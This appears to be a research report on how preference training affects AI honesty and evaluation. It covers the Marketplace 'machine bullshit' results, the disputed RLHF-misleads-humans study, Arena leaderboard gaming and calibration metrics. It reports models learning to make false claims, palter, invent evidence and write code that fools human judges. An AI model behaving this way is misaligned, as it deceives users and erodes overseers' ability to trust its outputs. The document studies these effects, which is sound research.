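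### False claims before and after training

Low utility alone doesn't prove that an assistant made false statements, since a customer can choose badly after accurate advice. To examine the statements themselves, the same research team (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Bullshit*) made three versions of the cheapest product in each Marketplace scenario, with the feature the customer wanted present, unspecified or absent. This gave 3,600 scenarios. A language model then classified what the assistant said about the feature. The table shows how often each assistant claimed that the feature was present.

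| Feature in the assistant's product list | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After training on immediate satisfaction, Llama-3-8B described a feature as present in 84.5% of cases where the feature was unspecified, up from 20.9%. It did the same in 67.9% of cases where its product list showed that the feature was absent, up from 11.8%. It reported that a feature was unspecified only 9.7% of the time, down from 62.3%.

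The claims also became much less informative. If the three situations are equally common, about 73% of the model's positive claims before training concerned features that were on the list, compared with 39% after training. For products that had the feature, correct positive claims rose from 87.5% to 97.8% because the model had become more likely to say "yes" in general. A developer who tested only those products would have concluded that training made the assistant more accurate.

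Other answers misled without stating anything false, which the researchers call paltering. Such answers aren't truthful either. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three vacuum cleaners available had one, and the cheapest had no filter type listed. The trained assistant recommended the cheapest as the lowest-priced option that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that its filter type was unknown or that the other two had HEPA filters.

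Paltering rose by 57.8 percentage points in Marketplace, as judged by another language model. In a regression that controlled for the other kinds of misleading language, an answer with paltering also lowered the customer's utility more after training (by 0.89) than before (by 0.49). These figures are less certain than the counts of false claims, because people disagree about what counts as paltering. When ten people judged each of 30 answers, their agreement was only slightly better than chance, and the judging model matched the majority 70% of the time.

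Training in the shop also increased paltering in other settings, but by less. It rose by about 8 points on a wider set of 2,400 scenarios, in which assistants played roles such as financial adviser or car salesperson, and by about 4 points on political questions.

### Did the model lose its beliefs or stop reporting them?

Training could have caused false claims by making the model worse at working out which features a product had, or by making it claim something different from what it had worked out. Liang and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the behaviour "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. This differs from lying because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to contradict it.

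To measure this indifference, the researchers asked the model separately whether a product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief $p$. They recorded its claim to the customer as $y$, with 1 for a claim that the feature was present and 0 for a claim that it wasn't. The Bullshit Index is

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - \left|r_{pb}(p,y)\right|, \qquad r_{pb}(p,y) = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

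Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of claims that are positive. The quantity $r_{pb}$ is an ordinary correlation in which one variable takes only two values. An index near 0 means claims closely follow beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a systematic liar's claims would. An index near 1 means claims are almost unrelated to beliefs.

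For example, suppose the model assigns four products probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% of having a feature. If it claims the feature for the first two and denies it for the others, the index is 0.01. If it also claims the feature for the third, the index rises to 0.35. If it claims the feature for all four, which is the most complete indifference, the index is undefined because the claims no longer vary.

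Training on immediate satisfaction raised the index by 0.285. Positive claims became more common at every level of belief, especially where the model's belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. In this report's terms, it became less honest but kept the relevant knowledge.

The experiment's design supports this reading, since the product list was in the prompt and the model didn't have to recall any facts. But its answer to a direct question may not show what it was representing while it wrote a sales pitch. Training may have taught it a way of talking to customers that a yes-or-no question didn't trigger. The belief question also had no option for "unspecified", which makes beliefs about unspecified features hard to interpret. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully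 capture a model's uncertainty, and that the index currently suits fairly simple tasks.

The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants, and another language model supplied all the training feedback. The researchers also chose the cheapest product because that was where an honest answer was most likely to disappoint the customer. The rise in false claims is still real, but the percentages describe these models in this shop and aren't estimates for commercial assistants.

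### Human judges with a time limit

In Marketplace the customer has no access to the evidence, whereas raters more often have access but too little time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied that second situation with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), presented at ICLR in 2025.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) from the QuALITY dataset. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The judges, 35 experienced readers, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. The judges, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Judges earned more for correct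 decisions.

Before the judging, the researchers had trained the models with reinforcement learning. For question answering, they tried a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each. Its correlation with the judges' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different judges' verdicts.

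Each pair of figures below shows the result before and after reinforcement learning.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in judges' approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

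Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not putting in less effort.

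Wen and colleagues compared the models' wrong answers before and after training. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing and its arguments were less likely to contradict themselves. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Judges found this code harder to follow and relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

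Models in the same study that were rewarded for actual correctness became more accurate, and their errors misled judges far less often. This suggests the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The dispute over these results

The original paper presents its training as a standard RLHF pipeline, and its importance depends largely on that description being accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and dispute the description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that, during training, the question-answering model was given only about the first tenth of a typical passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument,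 without any of the passage.

If that is right, the model usually couldn't work out the true answer and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so the only way to earn more reward was to argue more persuasively. That would explain why correctness stayed near 50% while approval rose. The paper doesn't mention either restriction.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments, question answering with the general reward model. Using the original code, they reproduced the finding that reward rose without accuracy improving. They then gave the model and the reward model the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, asked the model to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though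 it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The full passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy, and the newer model or the new prompts removed the original decline. The rerun didn't include human judges, so it can't show whether people would have found the corrected model's remaining errors more convincing. Its reward model also had instructions to distrust any quotation that an automatic check hadn't matched to the passage, which made it a better-informed judge than many human raters.

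The original researchers replied in the same publication. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who can't check a long article in the time available. They point out that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford long ones. They stand by their description of the deception as unintended because they never instructed the models to deceive or explicitly rewarded them for it, but they accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

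The reply is more convincing as a reason to withhold the passage from the reward model than from the model being trained to write answers. Raters often lack time to read a source, but the judges in this study had three minutes with the passage, so the reward model had less information than the judges it stood in for. Raters' lack of time doesn't explain why the model writing the answers should lack the passage too. A developer who wanted correct answers would normally supply it.

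The objections to the programming experiment are milder. About a third of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit and lost their endings. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the experiment.

### Which claims survive

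In their critique, Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can reward misleading answers, and add that training on user feedback has had this result in deployed products. Their rerun fits the theory, since training improved accuracy once the reward model had the evidence. They refute only the claim that the effect arose from an ordinary, well-run pipeline, and only for one of the question-answering experiments. The task-specific version probably has the same weakness, because its reward model also lacked the passage. The programming result still stands, but nobody has repeated it without the length limits.

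The measurements of human judgement are more reliable. Wen and colleagues' judges accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers, whatever caused the model to write them. A person with three minutes and a long passage to check is therefore a poor safeguard against persuasive errors. Liang and colleagues' participants likewise gave nearly equal immediate ratings to two assistants whose value differed greatly.

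Marketplace is the clearest evidence that training on uninformed ratings can produce false claims. The objection about missing information doesn't apply, because the assistant had the product list and could have answered honestly. The evidence is weaker because nothing else in the training rewarded accuracy, whereas commercial developers combine several signals and some of their users check the answers. None of these researchers compared a large assistant trained on ratings from real customers who knew the outcome with one trained on ratings from customers who didn't. Doing so would show how much of the effect remains under commercial conditions.

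## How do calibration metrics differ from usefulness scores?

A usefulness score records which answers people preferred, while a calibration metric measures how well a model's confidence matched the facts. The best-known usefulness score comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), the voting site that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. The table compares Arena's score with two measures that need an answer key.

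| | Arena score | Accuracy on a factual test | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two answers is better? | Is the answer correct? | Is the model right as often as its confidence implies? |
| Judge | The person who asked | A grader, often a language model | The same grader |
| Reference | Whatever the voter knows or looks up | A list of correct answers | The same list, plus the model's stated confidence |
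| Scale | Relative to other models | Absolute, for that set of questions | Absolute, for that set of questions |

An Arena score is relative, so it doesn't measure how often a model is right. If every model began inventing twice as many facts and voters kept choosing as before, no Arena score would change, but scores on a factual test would fall. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 1,000 short factual questions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 out of 100, and a model could rank first in Arena with a similar score. The test score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those the model attempted.

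### How votes become a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of voters' standards, lists the four ways to vote on a pair of answers on Arena: A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. According to its *FAQ*, votes made after the names appear don't count.

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula because counting wins alone would be unfair to a model that mostly faced strong opponents. Here the formula assigns a strength to each model instead of a reward to each answer.

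LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, describes how to find the strengths. Let $\hat{p}$ be the probability that the formula gives to a win for the left-hand model, and let $y$ be 1 if that model won and 0 if it lost. The best strengths are those that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\,y_k \ln \hat{p}_k + (1-y_k)\ln(1-\hat{p}_k)\right]$$

over all $n$ votes. The result also covers pairs of models that never met. If X beats Y in 60% of votes and Y beats Z in 60%, the odds of 1.5 multiply to 2.25, and the formula predicts that X would beat Z 69% of the time. Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess players, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

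The formula uses only differences between models, so when a voter presses "both are bad", the score cannot record that absolute judgement.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of Arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write that the site's ranking method assumes that the matches are a fair sample, that the models have a consistent order of strength, and that a chain of matches connects every model to every other. They found that 205 of 243 public models had nearly stopped appearing in matches, although the site listed only 47 as retired. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena partly addressed this in July 2025 by giving more weight to matches between models that seldom appear, which widened the margins of error. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

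**Adjusting for length and formatting.** Voters may choose an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. To separate these effects from other reasons for a vote, LMSYS added four features to the formula: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Miroyan and colleagues later used the same method for citations.

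Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, so a one-unit difference on the normalised scale multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.28. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that removing the effect of length can also remove some credit for quality, since a worked explanation makes an answer longer and may make it better. The adjustment also can't credit accuracy that voters didn't notice. If two answers have the same length and layout, and the false one wins because it sounds more certain, the adjusted score still counts that as a win on merit.

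Arena has kept finding influences of this kind. It later extended the adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. In August 2025 it returned its leaderboard for models with web search to the unadjusted formula, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. In 2026 it began turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena now corrects for both biases.

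### Do high-ranked models give more accurate answers?

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government-backed voting site Compar:IA, notes that rankings based on user votes measure preference, not factual accuracy directly, and Compar:IA says the same of its own ranking. Preference and accuracy could still be correlated, since better models tend to be better at many things. A fair comparison would test the same model versions for both, but the version developers enter in a ranking hasn't always been the one they release.

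In April 2025 Meta had an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard. Arena complained, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version and tightened its rules. The Decoder reports that the version without this optimisation did significantly worse. A developer can therefore gain many places by tuning a model for votes. Neither account gives accuracy figures, so the episode doesn't show that the tuned version was wrong more often.

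Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such tuning by training a model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of prompts drawn from the site, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so it can't measure how much a model would gain with real voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but Singh and colleagues point out that results on Arena-Hard correlate at 98.6% with the site's own, so some of the gain would probably carry over. The same training brought limited benefits on other tasks, which is more relevant to accuracy than the size of the gain on Arena-Hard.

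Tests with answer keys also have weaknesses. Haas and colleagues built their question set because an earlier one from OpenAI contained wrong reference answers, duplicate questions and too many questions on some topics. Developers can also tune a model to a factual test once they know its questions, so *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps some prompts private. Its main score is the average accuracy on four tasks, which involve images, recall from memory, web search and supplied documents.

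### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can also gain points by submitting several versions of a model privately and publishing only the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single answers. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025.

Even if all the versions are equally good, the luckiest one will score above its true strength. In symbols, if $\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_N$ are the estimated strengths of $N$ equally good versions, then

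$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{s}_k\right]$$

for any single version $k$. To see this in practice, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 the first time and 1,069 the second, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

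Arena replied that the gap between the identical model's two scores was noise, because their margins of error overlapped. A rough calculation supports this. If the margins are 95% intervals of about 21 points either way, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit that noise by keeping the best of many scores. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce one that large only about 3% of the time.

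The two sides also disagree about how much a developer can gain. The paper by Singh and colleagues gives two inconsistent results for its simulation, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release. Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere, where several of the critics work, to test nine.

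Arena is right that fresh votes correct for luck, and since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But fresh votes don't remove real differences in what voters like. If one of 27 versions wins votes because it flatters users more, it will keep winning them. Arena sees it as a benefit that testing helps developers find their best model, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets them test several versions before release. "Best" here means best liked, so the practice adds another round of optimisation towards whatever voters reward.

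### Audits of the votes

Surge AI, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, looked at 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It describes two in which the wrong answer won. One winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. The other claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, but the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

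The examples are convincing, but the 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't say how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, how it treated ties or how many of the disagreements concerned facts rather than taste. If every vote had a winner, random voting would have produced about 50% disagreement, so the votes would carry almost no information about quality as Surge AI judges it. The 68% agreement that Miroyan and colleagues found between experts and voters is mediocre but clearly better than chance. Both companies also have a financial interest in the question, since Surge AI competes for the money that developers spend on human judgement and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

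Surge AI also claims that voters skim for two seconds and that Arena has no quality control. The second claim is too strong, since Arena's changelog describes a filter, introduced in September 2025, that drops votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns. As for skimming, *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a small separate voting site that ran for four days at a conference and online. It counted only votes from people who had enough time to read both answers. After this and other checks, it kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%), though conference visitors are probably more careful than the general public.

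Filters like these remove careless votes but not honest votes from people who read both answers closely and didn't know how big a cake pan is. Arena has begun to supplement votes with other signals. Arena's *Product Changelog* announces an index, launched in October 2026, that measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or deceptively report a task as complete. In July 2026, the site also introduced rankings by reward models trained on its users' votes. These models would miss whatever those voters overlook.

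### Three ways to score confidence

As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) explain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the standard calibration metrics need only two inputs for each answer: the model's confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and a verdict $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

**Expected calibration error**, or ECE, sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Within each bin $B_m$ it compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

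$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|.$$

Zero is the best possible value. The **Brier score** does without bins and takes the average squared distance between confidence and verdict:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2.$$

The **log score** penalises each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what turned out to be the case:

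$$\mathrm{LS} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i\ln\hat{p}_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat{p}_i)\right].$$

Lower is better for both. Arena also minimises the log score when it fits its leaderboard. The formula is the same, but Arena sets $y$ to 1 when an answer wins a vote, while a calibration test sets it to 1 when an answer is correct. The model strengths that Arena estimates are therefore good predictors of votes.

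The Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a speaker gets the best expected score by reporting their real probability. To see why, suppose an assistant has a probability $p$ of being right and reports $q$. Its expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The assistant can't change the last term by choosing a different $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. For the log score, the expected penalty is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and its slope with respect to $q$ is

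$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above $p$, so the penalty is again lowest at $q = p$.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a developer used the plain distance $|q - y|$ instead of its square. An assistant with a 70% chance of being right would expect a penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70%, but only 0.30 if it claimed to be certain, so it would score better by overstating its confidence.

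The two proper scores treat extreme confidence differently. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 on the Brier score and about 4.6 on the log score. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty barely changes, while the log penalty rises to about 6.9. At 100%, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log penalty is infinite, so one such answer would make a model's average log penalty infinite. Which score is preferable depends on how bad a confident error would be.

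Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't a proper scoring rule. A model can reduce it to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

### Three assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose three assistants answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. Assistant A says it is 95% sure every time. Assistant B says it is 90% sure on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right, then says it is 40% sure on the other 40 and gets 16 right. Assistant C always says it is 70% sure.

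| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 95%) | 70% | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.93 |
| B (90% or 40%) | 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| C (always 70%) | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |

A's calibration error is 25 percentage points, the gap between its 95% confidence and its 70% accuracy. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.05^2 + 0.3 \times 0.95^2$, and nearly all of it comes from the 30 wrong answers.

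B and C are both perfectly calibrated, but C's confidence doesn't help a user tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose the user has time to check 40 of the 100 answers. With B, they would check the 40 lower-confidence answers and find 24 of its 30 errors. With C, they would have to pick at random and would find about 12. They would do no better with A, and A's tone might lead them not to check at all.

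The Brier score reflects both properties. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and always says 70% scores 0.21. A's overconfidence adds $0.25^2$, or 0.0625, to this value, and B's ability to separate likely from unlikely answers subtracts 0.06. Another common metric, AUROC, measures only this ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. B scores 0.79. A and C both score 0.5, the same as guessing, even though A is overconfident and C is calibrated. ECE doesn't distinguish B from C, because both are calibrated and it doesn't measure how informative their confidence is.

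Now suppose A and B compete for votes with the same answers in the same layout, and differ only in how sure they sound. On 60 questions both sound confident, and voters split evenly. On the other 40, A still sounds confident but B says it is probably wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that people tend to prefer assertive wording, so suppose 60% of voters choose A on these questions. A then wins 54% of all votes, which puts it about 28 points ahead on Arena's scale. Yet 24 of those 40 answers are false, and only B warned users about them. Adjusting for length and formatting would not remove A's lead, and an accuracy test would show a tie. A developer who looked at both results would release A without seeing any sign of a problem.

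The 60% is invented. Voters who recognised A's errors might well prefer B's doubts, and if enough of them did, B would lead instead.

### What calibration leaves out

Calibration metrics, like truthfulness metrics, don't measure whether an answer was worth giving. Factual tests grade only answers to the question asked, but in open conversation a model could stay well calibrated by making only safe, empty claims. A person rating those replies for usefulness would immediately mark them down.

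Calibration metrics can miss answers that mislead by omission. Suppose someone asks whether a museum opens on Mondays, and an assistant says with 95% confidence that it does. The museum normally opens on Mondays, but it is closed for repairs until spring. The answer is untruthful because it misleads, but a grader who checked it against the regular opening hours would mark it correct, so no calibration metric would show the problem. A rating the visitor gave after making the trip would reflect the omission.

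Most answers also don't include a confidence percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe three substitutes. A researcher can use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, ask it to state a number, or infer its confidence from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can disagree, so a model's word probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. The wording is more relevant to users because they see only the text. But a score based on wording depends on how the researcher phrased the request and on the number assigned to words like "probably".

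Another problem with ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence on 50 questions and 50% on another 50, and gets 35 right in each half. With separate bins, its ECE is 0.20. With a single bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. Very small bins can overstate the error. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 70% confidence, the number correct will differ from the expected seven by about 1.1 on average, by chance, so the measured error in that bin will average about 0.11.

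### The case for reporting calibration as standard

Despite these limits, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that every evaluation of a language model should report calibration next to its main result. They reviewed the technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks. The GPT-4 report had included calibration and the effect of RLHF on it, but later reports left this out. The researchers call their review an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases.

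Their main argument is that users can't treat two models that are each right 90% of the time as interchangeable if one flags its errors and the other states them as firmly as everything else. They add that researchers also rely on a model's confidence when they use one model to judge another or to generate training data, usually without checking that the confidence is meaningful. When models work in a chain, one model's overconfident mistake passes to the next.

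They also argue that reporting calibration would take little extra work. Benchmarks in multiple choice, short answers, mathematics and code already grade each answer, and most models can give a confidence level, so calibration would need only one more column in a table. They want leaderboards to add that column and reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw. Their position paper includes no new experiments, so it doesn't show that reporting calibration would lead developers to improve it.

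The proposal is good, but the choice of metric for the column matters. ECE alone would give assistant C a perfect mark, and developers could reach that mark by having their models report the same well-chosen confidence for every answer. The Brier score is less vulnerable to this but mixes calibration with accuracy. For example, an assistant that was right on 90 of 100 questions and always claimed 99% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.10, better than B's 0.15, despite being overconfident. Reporting accuracy, ECE and the Brier score together would show all of this with little extra work.

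None of these metrics yet works well for essays, plans and advice, where many different answers can be good and one answer may contain dozens of claims. Researchers haven't agreed how to define confidence or correctness for such text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest starting by grouping a model's possible answers by meaning. They think benchmarks with clear answers should begin reporting calibration without waiting for researchers to solve the problem for longer text.

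## Does training on preferences make models overconfident?

There are three ways to judge how confident an assistant is, and they can give different results. When asked which planet has the most moons, a model may give "Saturn" a probability of 80% (its token probability), reply "95%" when the user asks how sure it is (its stated confidence), and still write "Saturn has the most moons" without expressing any doubt. Researchers mostly study token probabilities, which they can read directly from an open model and compare with an answer key.

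Initial training on text favours calibrated token probabilities. Developers grade each prediction with the log score, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by giving each possible next word its real probability. Training for reward creates a different incentive, because token probabilities also determine how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance, and earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives them at those rates, its expected reward is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. If it always gives the likelier one, its expected reward is 0.70. Reward therefore pushes the probability of that answer towards 100%, although it will be wrong 30% of the time.

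This happens even if the reward is perfectly accurate, and the KL penalty limits it but doesn't prevent it. But the argument doesn't imply that the model will overstate its confidence when asked. That would happen only if the reward favoured high stated confidence or assertive prose, or if training produced either as a side effect.

### The early findings

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. Their RLHF models at first looked poorly calibrated, but a single adjustment that made all the probabilities less extreme largely corrected this on several tests.

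OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with two plots of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training (everything a developer does to a model after its initial training on text). The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from under one percentage point to about seven. The test used only part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and took the model's confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D. It didn't cover stated confidence or prose answers, and it didn't separate the effect of RLHF from the rest of post-training.

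Post-trained models also differ greatly in calibration. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answers to US medical exam questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. When GPT-3.5 gave its answers a similar probability, only 55% were right. OpenAI had trained both models on human feedback.

Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked models trained on human feedback to state their confidence as a number. These numbers were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the error. This suggests that a model can retain some information about its uncertainty after its token probabilities stop reflecting it. However, a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence also tends to be too high.

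*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extended the comparison beyond multiple choice by grouping a model's possible answers by meaning and testing whether the probability of each meaning is calibrated. Pretrained models did well, including some with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could asking the model to reason step by step before answering. The paper proposes that calibration depends on whether the model can predict, before it starts to write, how likely it is to give each answer. A model that works out its answer as it writes can't do this, so it can lose calibration without any training on ratings.

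### What post-training does as a whole

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. It tests the post-trained versions both with the plain prompt used for the pretrained ones and in the chat format that assistants normally use. The table gives averages over the six models.

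| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, plain prompt | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training tripled the error, and the chat format added a little more. The increase varied widely between models. In chat format, the error was 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.421 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, although the two had similar errors before post-training. In all three model families, the larger model had the lower error after post-training.

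This is good evidence that post-training harms the calibration of token probabilities. But post-training usually combines imitation of example answers with training on preferences, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Zhu and colleagues found that the main causes were instruction tuning and model-written training data, neither of which requires anyone to rate answers.

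### Do reward models prefer high confidence?

Ratings can cause overconfidence through the reward model. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They changed each prompt to ask for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then added a random score to each answer. Given two copies of the same answer, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

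The experiment tested numerical confidence scores at the end of an answer, not confident wording. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so the reward models can't have learned to prefer high ones from people choosing between scores. The models may have generalised from raters' liking for assertive prose, which Hosking and colleagues observed, but nobody has shown that they did.

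The training results are less clear than the reward model results. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF makes stated confidence less calibrated than it was after supervised training. Yet for Llama3-8B, RLHF lowered the calibration error in nine of twelve comparisons (six sets of questions, each with and without step-by-step reasoning). For Mistral-7B, it raised the error in most comparisons, but only slightly.

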